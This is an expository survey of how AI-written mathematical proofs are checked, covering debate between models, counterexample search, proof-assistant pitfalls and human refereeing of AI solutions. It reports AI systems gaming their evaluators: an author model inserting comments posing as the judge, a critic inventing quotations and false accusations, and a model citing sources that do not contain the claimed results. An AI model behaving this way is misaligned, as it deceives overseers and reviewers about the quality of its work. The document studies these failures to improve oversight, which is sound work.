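Without a critic, the author learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and rewards kept rising while real accuracy fell.

With a critic, those tricks did not take over and accuracy held up. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key. The later stability is more useful than the small gain over the baseline's peak, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

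Kenton and colleagues also tested a format without a critic, in which the author had to write numbered steps with a character limit on each. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell faster, so dividing a solution into short steps did not protect this judge from an author trained to persuade it.

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning at length. Letting the author answer the critic then made the judge more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy that the stronger judge had reached without a reply. In preliminary tests, a reply did not help the stronger judge.

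These results all concern final answers. A solution with a correct answer was supposed to win even if its argument was bad, so a judge who saw a flaw still had to work out the right answer. In a debate about a proof, one confirmed fatal flaw is enough to reject the proof, which should make judging easier, but no one has shown that the results hold for proofs.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a more structured debate to sort 195 proposed answers to 58 hard competition problems. Five copies of GPT-5.2 had different jobs, such as checking the conditions of theorems or solving the problem independently. They argued for up to five rounds, and in each round every copy had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check. Each then reported that the evidence supported the answer, that it refuted the answer, or that the reasoning was "insufficient but not refuted". An answer passed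 only if at least three copies reported supporting evidence.

| Average over three trials | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Correct answers rejected (of 58) | 27.7 | 21.0 |

Both kinds of mistake became rarer, whereas rejecting an answer on any objection makes one kind rarer and the other more common. But the debate used up to 25 calls per answer, while the single judge used one. Cheng and colleagues did not compare the debate with 25 separate readings, so the arguing may account for only part of the improvement. The debate still rejected more than a third of the correct answers, in some cases because a copy had raised a mathematically wrong objection.

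The judge also has to check the critic's objections. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract puzzles. Debate improved the judge's verdicts for three pairs but not for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge treated each objection as a claim to verify rather than as testimony to summarize. Their related post, *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), adds a mathematics test and reports that the judge must also have a certain minimum ability.

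Debate can also help human judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about little-known developments in science and technology, a task that did not involve following a derivation. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but did not improve when they heard only one side. This is a real gain for people who often started with a false belief, though 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for AI judges, which also had no derivation to follow, were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

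### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

A judge can't read every step of a very long proof. In a recursive debate, the author splits the main claim into subclaims, the refuter picks one it considers false, and the author splits that one in turn, until they reach a claim the judge can check directly. The same kind of search reduced 2,401 steps to 28 in a hierarchical proof. The debate works only if the refuter can tell which subclaim is false.

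*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest author splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that an honest opponent cannot find the false one, even if both sides know that it exists. The problem arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

For example, suppose the author claims that N is prime, but N is the product of two primes with thousands of digits each. A fast test shows that N is not prime without revealing its factors. The author divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that N has no divisor in it. One of these subclaims must be false. The refuter has to identify it and then repeat this for smaller and smaller ranges, which would require factoring N. No known method can do that in a reasonable time. The author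 may not know which subclaim is false either. The refuter could show the judge the fast test in this case, but many false claims have no such shortcut.

One solution is to abandon the recursion. In an earlier protocol, the author had to write out the whole argument in advance, in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. An honest debater can then always win without much more computing than its opponent, but the text for a long proof may be enormous.

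Prover–estimator debate keeps the recursion and moves the burden of finding the disputed point to the author:

1. The author, called the prover, splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The refuter, called the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The author picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues on that subclaim. If the author cannot identify a wrong probability, the refuter wins.

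In the example with N, the refuter can express doubt without knowing which range contains the divisor. The author doesn't know either, so it can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest refuter can win on average against a dishonest author while using a comparable amount of computation. For an honest author to win, its argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot greatly change the probability of the main claim. If exactly one of 1,000 necessary subclaims is false and nobody knows which, each is 99.9% likely to be true, yet the main claim is certainly false. A sound argument with 1,000 necessary subclaims can look the same to the refuter, so the protocol rejects both.

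This looks like a serious restriction for mathematics, where a proof usually needs every step to be right. Proofs with few steps at each level may be less affected. If each of seven subclaims is 99.9% likely to be true, the probability that all seven are true is at least 99.3%.

The paper also illustrates the problem it studies, because an earlier preprint had an error in its main theorem. The preprint defined stability using the probability of a subclaim given others, but the proof needed the probability of each subclaim by itself. Three of the current authors found and corrected the error.

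Practical evidence is scarce and so far discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover–estimator game on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. They report misaligned incentives even though they carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Gaming a refuter

A refuter that earns a reward for every objection will flood the checker with them. A penalty for wrong objections discourages this. If an upheld objection earns 1 and a dismissed one costs c, an objection with probability q of success is worth raising when

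q > c/(1 + c).

With no penalty, every objection is worth raising. When the penalty c is 1, an objection is worth raising only if the refuter is more than 50% sure of it, and when c is 4, more than 80% sure. The heavier penalty therefore suppresses an objection that is 60% likely to be right, which most readers would want to hear.

The penalty depends on the judge's rulings, so a weak judge may reward bluffs. Kenton and colleagues instructed their critic to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because it was rewarded only for attacks. Against the standard judge, it sometimes quibbled about the wording of the problem. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the author of misreading the question. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words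 fixed this, but they leave an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. A simple program could at least reject any objection whose quotation does not appear in the proof.

An author can also learn the habits of a particular refuter. If the refuter always attacks steps that begin with "clearly", the author can delete the word without filling the gap in the argument. A fixed refuter is easier to exploit, and in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues, training against fixed critics worked no better than training without a critic. Changing the refuter from time to time, or continuing to train it, means that the author has to hide a flaw from more than one kind of attack.

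No reward scheme helps when the author and the refuter make the same mistake. If both accept the false claim that a set with no opposite pair must have elements of one sign, the refuter will pass step 2 however many times it runs. A different model may help, but as Iyengar's judges showed, several models often miss the same error. A program that tests small sets of integers would still find the counterexample {1, −2}.

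Readers may also mistake a lack of objections for proof. Suppose half of all proofs are flawed and the refuter has the 60% and 10% rates used above. After one run without an objection, the chance that the proof is flawed is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 31%.

Four independent runs without an objection reduce the chance that a proof is flawed to about 4%. But if half of the flaws are hard to find, as in the example with correlated runs, the chance is 15%, and it rises to 62% on a difficult problem where 90% of submitted proofs are flawed.

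Le Duc and Liberti's verifier must give evidence when it rejects a proof but not when it accepts one. Cheng and colleagues' rule is safer in this respect, because an unrefuted answer still fails unless at least three of the five copies report evidence for it. Le Duc and Liberti's system reported solutions to five of the six 2025 olympiad problems and to almost a third of 66 conjectures in number theory. In November 2025 they warned readers not to treat any of these proofs as correct yet, because people were still checking them.

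## Counterexample search

In a counterexample search, a person, a program or a language model looks for a specific object that makes a claim false. The search does not have to follow the proof, so it can avoid a mistake that the author and a refuter share. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) defines a counterexample as an input that meets all of a claim's conditions but makes its proposition false. A checker has to confirm both that the conditions hold and that the proposition fails. For example, the set {3, −3} has two elements and sum 0, so it breaks the inequality |sum of S| ≥ |S|, but it is not a counterexample to the running example because it contains an opposite pair, which the claim's conditions exclude.

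### What there is to refute

A derivation offers three kinds of target:

| Target | The object must satisfy | It must break |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem | The theorem's assumptions | The theorem's conclusion |
| A lemma or step | The assumptions in force at that point | The lemma or step |
| An inference | The facts the author cites for a step | The step |

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, separates the theorem from its lemmas. He imagines a class discussing Euler's formula V − E + F = 2 for the vertices, edges and faces of a polyhedron. The teacher presents a proof based on an idea of Cauchy's:

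1. Remove one face and stretch the rest flat, as if it were rubber. It is now enough to show that V − E + F = 1.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays the same.
3. Remove the triangles one by one. Along with the face, each removal takes away either one edge or two edges and a vertex, so the total stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

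A pupil points out that removing a triangle from the middle of a flattened cube removes no edges or vertices. Lakatos calls this a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma. A global counterexample would refute the theorem, but the cube satisfies it, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher changes step 3 to remove only triangles on the boundary. The pupil then finds an order in which removing the eighth triangle removes two edges and no vertices, and splits the network in two.

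Another pupil suggests a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside. It has V − E + F = 4, so it is a global counterexample. It is also a local one, because nobody can stretch its surface flat after removing a single face.

An object can also refute the theorem without refuting any stated lemma. Gregory Currie, writing about Lakatos, explains that the proof must then rely on a hidden lemma that the object refutes. In a proof by cases, the hidden lemma can be an unstated claim that the cases cover every possibility.

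Inferences need a separate counterexample search because a step can be true even when the reason given for it does not imply it. For example, if a set S of non-zero integers never contains both n and −n, its elements have different absolute values. But if the author's only stated reason is that the elements are non-zero integers, the inference is invalid, because 1 and −1 are non-zero integers with the same absolute value.

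The step from n × n = 3x to "Thus 3 | n" is harder to test because no whole number n is a counterexample. A checker can try the same argument with a different number in place of 3. With 4, n = 2 and x = 1 give 2 × 2 = 4 × 1, but 4 does not divide 2. The step must therefore depend on some property that 3 has and 4 lacks, and the proof does not mention one.

### A true theorem with a false step

The set {−2, −1, 1, 2} has eight non-empty subsets without an opposite pair. Six of them satisfy |sum of S| ≥ |S|. The other two, {1, −2} and {−1, 2}, are counterexamples to the theorem, so a person could find one by hand in about a minute.

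Now suppose the author uses the same false step to prove something else.

Claim: if S never contains both d and −d, then |S| is at most the largest absolute value in S.

1. S has no opposite pair.
2. So all elements of S have the same sign.
3. So their absolute values are |S| different positive integers, and the largest of these is at least |S|.

This theorem is true. Two different integers have the same absolute value only if they are opposites, so the absolute values are all different. The proof is still flawed because it relies on step 2, which is false. A program searching for counterexamples to the theorem would never find one, but if it tested step 2 it would quickly find {1, −2}.

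Searching for counterexamples to each step also helps when the theorem is false. Suppose a program picks random pairs of different non-zero integers between −100 and 100, skipping pairs that sum to zero.

| Claim | Share of pairs that refute it |
|---|---|
| Original theorem | 1% |
| New theorem | 0% |
| Step 2, in either proof | 50% |

Any pair with different signs refutes step 2. To refute the original theorem, the absolute values must also differ by exactly one, as in {37, −38}. If the integers go up to n, 1/n of the pairs refute the theorem, while half refute step 2 regardless of n. With integers up to 100, a search of 100 random pairs has a 37% chance of finding no counterexample to the theorem, whereas a search of ten pairs has a 99.9% chance of refuting step 2.

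This is why explicit lemmas make counterexample search more effective. Lakatos's teacher remarks that breaking up a conjecture gives criticism "more targets", and in this example the extra target is also much easier to refute. Numbered steps and modules give a program a list of statements to test. With ordinary prose, someone must first work out what each sentence claims and which assumptions apply to it.

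### How automatic tools search

Proof assistants, the programs in which people write formal proofs, often include tools that look for counterexamples before the user spends time on a proof. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (2019) describes Quickcheck, which runs automatically whenever a user enters a lemma in the proof assistant Isabelle. For instance, a user might claim that joining two lists and reversing the result gives the first list reversed, followed by the second list reversed. The lists [1] and [2] refute this, because reversing [1, 2] gives [2, 1], not [1, 2].

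Random testing generates objects, evaluates the claim on each one and reports any failure. Lean's Plausible library does this. *SeQLean* (2026) uses it to look for databases on which two supposedly equivalent queries give different answers. It generates many small databases instead of a few large ones, and shrinks any counterexample to a minimal one. Similarly, a program that had refuted step 2 with {1, −2, 7, 15} could shrink the set to {1, −2}.

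Exhaustive testing tries every object up to a size limit, so it can't miss a small counterexample by chance. According to *αCheck* (2017), Isabelle uses exhaustive testing by default.

Bounded model finding also covers every object up to a limit, but it turns the search into a logic puzzle. Isabelle's tool for this is Nitpick, which *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) describes. For step 2, with integers from −2 to 2, the method would work like this:

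1. Create four true-or-false variables, one each for whether S contains 1, 2, −1 and −2.
2. Turn the assumption into rules: S does not contain both 1 and −1, or both 2 and −2.
3. Add the negation of step 2: S contains 1 or 2, and it also contains −1 or −2.
4. Give the rules to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that obey all of them.

The solver returns {1, −2} or {−1, 2}. For the new theorem, it would report that no solution exists, which proves that the theorem has no counterexample in this range but does not rule out one outside it. The range from −30 to 30 contains about 2 × 10¹⁴ non-empty sets of non-zero integers with no opposite pair. That is too many to test one by one, but a solver can often rule out huge numbers of cases together. Other solvers work with integers directly and need no range.

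Most of the evidence for what these tools catch is anecdotal, and many of the anecdotes involve missing assumptions. *Integrating Testing and Interactive Theorem Proving* (2011) describes first-year students who used the proof assistant ACL2s to reason about programs and often left out a necessary assumption. Without a counterexample, they could not tell whether their conjecture was false or their proof just needed more lemmas. The paper also describes an expert's false conjecture, which ACL2s refuted immediately. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* reports that Nitpick helped to state a lemma about interleaving two lists by showing which conditions were necessary and which could be dropped.

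### Counterexamples from language models

A language model can suggest objects that random testing would rarely produce, and a program can then check them. *SeQLean* accepts a counterexample from a language model only if Lean confirms it.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained one small model to propose counterexamples and another to prove in Lean that they work. To create training problems, they took theorems verified in Lean and removed an assumption from each. If they removed "S never contains both d and −d" from the new theorem, for example, {1, −1} would refute what remained. This method produced about 575,000 problems, though some have no counterexample because the theorem holds without the removed assumption.

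Counterexamples like this also support Lamport's text search for unused assumptions, which helps only if the checker knows that the theorem fails without them.

Li and colleagues compared their models with nine others on three tests. The table shows how many claims each refuted.

| Test | Claims | Best other model, one attempt | Trained models, one attempt | Trained models, nine attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
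| Claims from textbooks of counterexamples | 1,058 | 127 | 222 | 302 |
| Reasoning steps from AI-written formal proofs | about 3,000 | 144 | 213 | 295 |
| Faulty formal translations of true theorems | about 3,000 | 111 | 174 | 313 |

The reasoning steps are the closest to ordinary proof checking, and the trained models refuted about 10% of them in nine attempts. The number of false steps is unknown, so the models' recall could be much higher. These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and most of the models they beat are now old.

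Current AI systems are far stronger than earlier ones, and AI has disproved both Erdős's unit distance conjecture and the Jacobian conjecture. To see how models do on less famous problems, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, took one conjecture from each of 200 randomly chosen recent papers. They gave the conjectures to GPT-5.6 Sol, then the unresolved ones to GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, and those still unresolved to GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A fresh instance of the same model reviewed each one, and 84% passed, but no expert checked them.

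Many of the counterexamples were very simple. AI reviewers rated about 60% of those from the first two rounds as "off-the-shelf", meaning that they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. These included a ring of five points, a graph with a single point, and, for a conjecture in number theory, the trivial group, which has only one element. In a significant share of cases, the reviewer thought the authors had probably meant to exclude the object, even though the prompt told the models to interpret each conjecture as its authors intended. But in the final round, five of the six counterexamples involved a non-obvious choice.

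The median attempt cost between $0.41 and $1.71, depending on the round, so trying standard examples on every important lemma in a proof would be affordable. Somebody would still have to sort the results, because some counterexamples, such as {1, −2}, show that the argument itself fails, while others disappear when the author adds the word "non-trivial" and reveal only a missing assumption, a real flaw that is usually easy to repair.

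### A case study in combinatorics

An independently known value can refute a result just as a counterexample can. In August 2026, Padhi reported solving problems posed by the mathematician Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators (*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*). Anthropic's Claude supplied the ideas, proofs and code. Padhi, whose mathematical training consisted of one university course in multivariable calculus, ran the computations and looked for errors.

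Padhi found it especially useful to ask what independently known quantity agrees with the result, what the output would look like if the result were wrong, and how long the computation will take.

An outside comparison was most clearly useful for a chain of five reductions. Each reduction agreed with the one before it, but an early mistake could have passed down the whole chain. A 20-line script compared the end result with seven exact values, and all seven matched. Padhi also tried new tools on solved problems before using them on open ones. One trial revealed that a routine in a software library failed on the library's own examples.

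Asking what a wrong result would look like is particularly useful when a search finds nothing. Some of Padhi's programs searched for formulas of a given form that matched known data. An empty result could mean that the program had allowed too few terms, or that no formula of that form was possible. To tell these apart, Padhi had the programs report how many candidates existed before the comparison with the data. In another case, a numerical fault filled a table with noise, and the program reported no solution of any size. Padhi also ran deliberately incomplete versions of some calculations, which ought to fail, to make sure that the check could fail.

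Small cases misled Padhi in a study of Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular chocolate bar and whoever takes the poisoned corner square loses. In positions with three rows of b squares followed by q rows of one square, the player to move loses against perfect play when q = 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 for b = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. This suggests the rule q = 2b − 3, which predicts 11 for b = 7, but the correct value is 12. A similar rule for positions with four rows of b squares also worked for five values and failed at the sixth.

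Padhi reports that comparison with a known quantity caught every error in the paper's list and inspection caught none. This is good evidence that such comparisons work. It is poor evidence against careful reading, because someone with one calculus course could not inspect these proofs as an expert would. The list also leaves out any errors that no comparison exposed.

Comparing only final values would have missed flaws like the one in the new theorem about S, where the result is right but the argument is wrong. Padhi also tested some intermediate claims. For one lemma about permutations, Padhi compared three candidate rules with a brute-force count. One rule's totals were too low and another's were too high, which left only the correct rule.

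### Numerical checks that mislead

A numerical estimate can appear to settle before it is accurate. Padhi estimated a constant by extrapolating from the first 110 terms of a sequence and got 0.5212860373. Using 500 terms and more than one method of extrapolation gave 0.52128605909, so the earlier estimate was wrong from the eighth decimal place. The earlier extrapolated values were still rising, but too slowly for this to be obvious.

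Simulations have a similar problem. Koren warns that a check may succeed only on the random seed it used, which is the number that determines a program's random choices. Koren tested claims about the grading scheme with simulations that used a single seed. The simulations supported several correct claims, including a prediction that an instructor's best average grade would be 3.40 whatever the other instructors did.

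An author can also try several seeds and report only the best result. With 100 random pairs per seed, an author who tries ten seeds has a 99% chance of getting at least one run that finds no counterexample to the original false theorem. The checker should therefore choose the seed, or at least see the results for every seed the author tried.

More tests help, but only gradually. If N independent random tests all pass, they rule out failure rates above roughly 3/N with 95% confidence. A theorem must hold in every case, so even a million passes would not prove it.

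### How a false claim can survive a search

A test passes automatically if the object does not satisfy the claim's assumptions. Suppose a program builds S by tossing a coin for each non-zero integer from −50 to 50. S avoids every opposite pair with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, which is less than one in a million. The program could generate 10,000 sets and report 10,000 passes for the original false theorem, but there is a 99% chance that none of the sets would satisfy its assumption. The program should instead choose, for each n from 1 to 50, whether to include n, −n or neither. Isabelle's Quickcheck can construct some suitable generators from a claim's assumptions, but *αCheck* notes that users of the original QuickCheck may have to write sophisticated ones themselves.

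The conclusion can be empty too. *FVSpec* (2026), which turns tests of Python programs into Lean theorems, describes a theorem about the output of a function whose output type has only one possible value, so every such function passes. To guard against empty tests, a checker can count how many of the tested objects met the assumptions and run the same test on a claim known to be false.

Some claims are too abstract for Quickcheck and Nitpick, which can test only claims that are, broadly speaking, computable. These tools could not have tested the false assertion about two measures in quantum field theory, for example, because no program can list the relevant objects and evaluate the claim on each.

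Claims that something exists are also hard to refute, since that means ruling out every candidate. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) extends Plausible to handle some of these claims. The extended version looks for an upper limit on the candidates, proves the limit correct, and tries every candidate within it.

An author can make a false claim harder to refute by leaving a constant unspecified. For example, it is false that some constant C satisfies |S| ≤ |sum of S| + C whenever S has no opposite pair, but no single set refutes this claim, because a larger C would accommodate that set. If the author must specify C = 10, however, {1, 2, …, 10, −55} refutes the claim, since it has eleven elements and its sum is zero.

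An author who chooses the test range can stop just before the first failure, for instance at 24 for the earlier claim about numbers divisible by 2, divisible by 3 or prime. A range chosen in good faith can also be far too small. George Pólya's conjecture about prime factors, which Haselgrove disproved in 1958, first fails at 906,150,257.

An author can respond to a counterexample by changing the definitions to exclude it, which Lakatos calls monster-barring. In his classroom dialogue, when the hollow cube refutes Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, one pupil insists that it is not really a polyhedron and offers a new definition. Another pupil refutes the formula again with two tetrahedra joined along an edge, and the first pupil changes the definition again. A classmate then sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. According to Lakatos, the mathematician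 Richard Baltzer proposed something very similar in 1860.

Narrowing a theorem can be a good repair, as long as the author states the change. But no search can refute a theorem whose assumptions already contain its conclusion, so a checker also has to compare the revised definitions with the original ones.

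## Refereeing AI-written proofs in practice

An expert can often see quickly that an author has narrowed a definition or misquoted a theorem, but few people know any one area of research mathematics that well. When many AI-written proofs arrive at once, those experts' time is the first thing to run short. Two events in 2026 tested this. In one, about 30 specialists refereed 39 AI-written solutions, and in the other, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts for anyone to read.

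### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

First Proof ran its second batch much like a journal. Mathematicians contributed ten problems they had solved but not published, and four AI systems had 24 hours to write solutions of up to 12 pages each. One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. The editors gave each solution a random animal name to hide which system had written it. The referees then met at Harvard for two days in June, and two or three of them read each solution.

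Abouzaid and colleagues published the editors' decision on every solution. Counting them up gives this distribution:

| Grade | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

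The first two grades count as passes. When some referees asked how to tell minor revisions from major ones, the editors told them to imagine another expert fixing the error, and to choose "minor" only if they would be confident enough not to check the fix. Bad writing alone could not lower the grade of a correct, comprehensible solution below "minor revisions".

The referees agreed closely on which solutions should pass. The published summaries mention two disagreements over grades, one between "flawless" and "minor" and one between "major" and "reject", and neither affected whether the solution passed. The test set that Barkallah and colleagues built from the same reports also suggests close agreement. They dropped one system, then kept only solutions whose referees all found serious flaws or all found essentially none. The dropped system was probably Princeton's, which passed only one problem.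 If so, all 13 failures from the other three systems were kept, which means the referees were unanimous on each of them. Only three of the five "essentially flawless" solutions were kept.

First Proof's referees agreed much more closely than the 12 mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's study, who split 7–5 over a five-line proof. First Proof's referees were specialists in each problem's field and had a practical test for how serious a gap was. They could also ask each other to clarify the mathematics, which may have brought their verdicts closer together. But they would also have agreed if they had all missed the same flaw. Nobody planted errors in the solutions, so we don't know what share of the flaws the referees caught.

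The rule for judging gaps in a proof matters as much as the choice of referees. Nie and colleagues wrote two rules for testing AI checkers. Under their olympiad rule, a missing non-trivial argument is a substantial error even if the intended strategy is clear. Under their rule for First Proof solutions, the same omission is minor if the author states the claim, gives a coherent route to it, and nobody has shown that the route fails. The second rule suits experts, who often write in outline, but it also gives an author a reason to sketch a plausible route through the hardest step and leave the checker to show that it fails.

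### Citations in place of the hardest step

One of the four systems was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and its prompt amounted to a proof format. It asked for careful lemmas, and for either a complete proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. The model failed on five problems. In all five, a citation stood where the hardest argument should have been:

- In a probability problem, the cited sources did not contain either of the two key lemmas.
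- In a geometry problem, the solution quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem itself. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, which contains no such result.
- In a problem about random differential equations, it quoted a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere.
- In a problem about matroids, it appealed to standard arguments and cited important works that had nothing to do with the claim.
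- In a problem about operator algebras, it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it.

The prompt let the model either prove a lemma or cite a paper for it, so the model could avoid proving the hardest lemma, whether or not its training had rewarded doing so. Proving that lemma takes a new idea, but a citation takes only one line. The format would be safer if each citation had to state the theorem exactly and show that its conditions hold, as Sun's step-by-step method requires.

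Software that only confirms a cited paper exists would not have helped with the geometry problem, because the paper is real. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tried such a tool on eight AI-written proofs for problems in the first batch. It confirmed 16 of 22 citations, including one that gave an author the wrong initials. All eight proofs were wrong, but the tool found no definite fabrications.

In the random-equations solution, the model correctly identified the disputed property as the "key point" but justified it with a false citation. All three referees rejected the solution, but Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

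Referees could refute other solutions with much less work. The first page of one geometry solution contained two inequalities about a pair of rectangles. Enlarging both rectangles by a factor c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so the inequalities can't hold at every scale. For the probability problem, referees constructed a counterexample to a lemma in one solution. In another, they noticed that even a slightly weaker version of an unproved lemma would settle an open conjecture, which is a good reason to distrust the lemma.

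Several solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, and all of them failed. One opened with a statement that it was only partial, then continued as if it were complete. The grader that Dang and colleagues studied sometimes accepted a proof that opened this way, but all three human referees rejected it.

Correct solutions also took effort to check. One referee found a flawless solution hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, so the referees had to work out what it meant. A third included explanations of trivial algebra, such as (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1.

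### A penalty for wrong proofs

First Proof changed the scoring for its third batch, in October 2026. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so good writing could not raise a proof's correctness score. Incorrect solutions could score below zero, while blank answers and admitted partial results scored zero for correctness. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this counts the burden of reading a wrong proof as part of the evaluation.

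If a system gained 1 point for a correct solution and lost 1 for a wrong one, it would do best to submit only proofs it thought were more likely right than wrong. The penalty for a refuter's wrong objections has a similar effect.

Five systems took part. ProofCouncil, an academic team's system that calls several models, passed nine of the ten problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed seven. Anthropic's Siege left some problems blank and passed three. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, passed none. First Proof (2026) reports major errors in every solution Humanize submitted. A penalty helps only if the author can tell that a proof is likely to be wrong, and flags have the same main limit.

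GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cost $36 in total, or $3.60 each. Thirty referees spent two days grading at most 50 solutions, which is at least 1.2 working days of expert time per solution. A benchmark that penalizes bad proofs gives developers a reason to filter them out before an expert has to read them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts over a sign error. The error broke an argument in only one of them, but the other two relied on a related construction, according to a Chinese financial news site, 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each withdrawn manuscript and revised 14 others. Some revisions repaired proofs or corrected statements, while others clarified assumptions or dependencies or replaced an outdated citation.

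The three withdrawals show why a large release needs a record of which results depend on which. With such a record, a reader who finds a false step can list every theorem whose proof relies on it. The dependency graph of a modular proof makes this possible within a single paper.

The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only problems found within a few days. If each of the 30 referees in First Proof's second batch worked for both days of the meeting, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. At that rate, refereeing all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 working days, or roughly five years of one person's time. Nobody is an expert in all the fields involved, and many of the manuscripts may be harder to read than a 12-page solution.

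Selection makes careful reading more important. The model attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released results on 372. If every failed attempt had produced a flawed proof and OpenAI's checks had passed 1% of them, about 36 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be flawed. The real number could be much lower, since many attempts may have ended without a proof.

According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI reported full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The results included 78 counterexamples, which a reader can sometimes check without following how the model found them. Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and in November the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, gave a figure of about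 45% of the papers.

A group of professional mathematicians that aims to protect mathematics from AI called the release a display of power rather than scholarship. OpenAI replied that it welcomed scrutiny and that correcting manuscripts is a normal part of research. Both have a point. Mathematicians correct preprints all the time, but human authors have usually read their own papers first. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* argues that every publication system assumes this first check, and that no number of later reviewers can replace it. The team behind the paper had the same problem on a smaller scale, and estimates that reviewing everything its own agents produced in a few weeks would take months.

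### What Lean code removes and what it leaves

When a complete proof compiles in Lean, a referee no longer has to check its steps. Lean would have rejected the sign error, for example, if the code had covered the argument containing it. The referee still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, that the definitions are the usual ones, and that nothing in the code stands in for a missing proof. Leech and colleagues report that four days after OpenAI's release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

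A very small difference can make a false theorem provable. The running example assumes that a set S of non-zero integers is not empty and never contains both d and −d. Here are two ways to write the second assumption in Lean:

```
Intended:  ∀ d ∈ S, -d ∉ S
Written:   ∀ d, -d ∉ S
```

The first line means that for every d in S, −d is not in S. The second line means that −d is not in S for every integer d, whether or not d is in S. Since every integer is the negative of some integer, the second line implies that S is empty. This contradicts the other assumption, and contradictory assumptions imply anything, so Lean would accept a proof that |sum of S| ≥ |S|, and every step of that proof would be valid.

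A referee can catch a misstated formal assumption without reading the proof by testing it on a set that should satisfy it. The set {1, 2} meets the intended assumption but not the written one.

Definitions need the same care. In First Proof's second batch, Princeton's system invented a wrong definition of "proper proximality", the property it had to prove, so its argument had nothing to do with the problem. A Lean file could contain the same wrong definition and still compile.

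Lean also lets an author add new axioms, or write "sorry" in place of a proof, which makes Lean accept the statement provisionally. Searching the code for these is easy, but someone has to interpret the results. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten other results with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reports that the main formal proofs contained no "sorry". But files that only state the theorems for comparison can contain it deliberately, so a text search could raise a false alarm.

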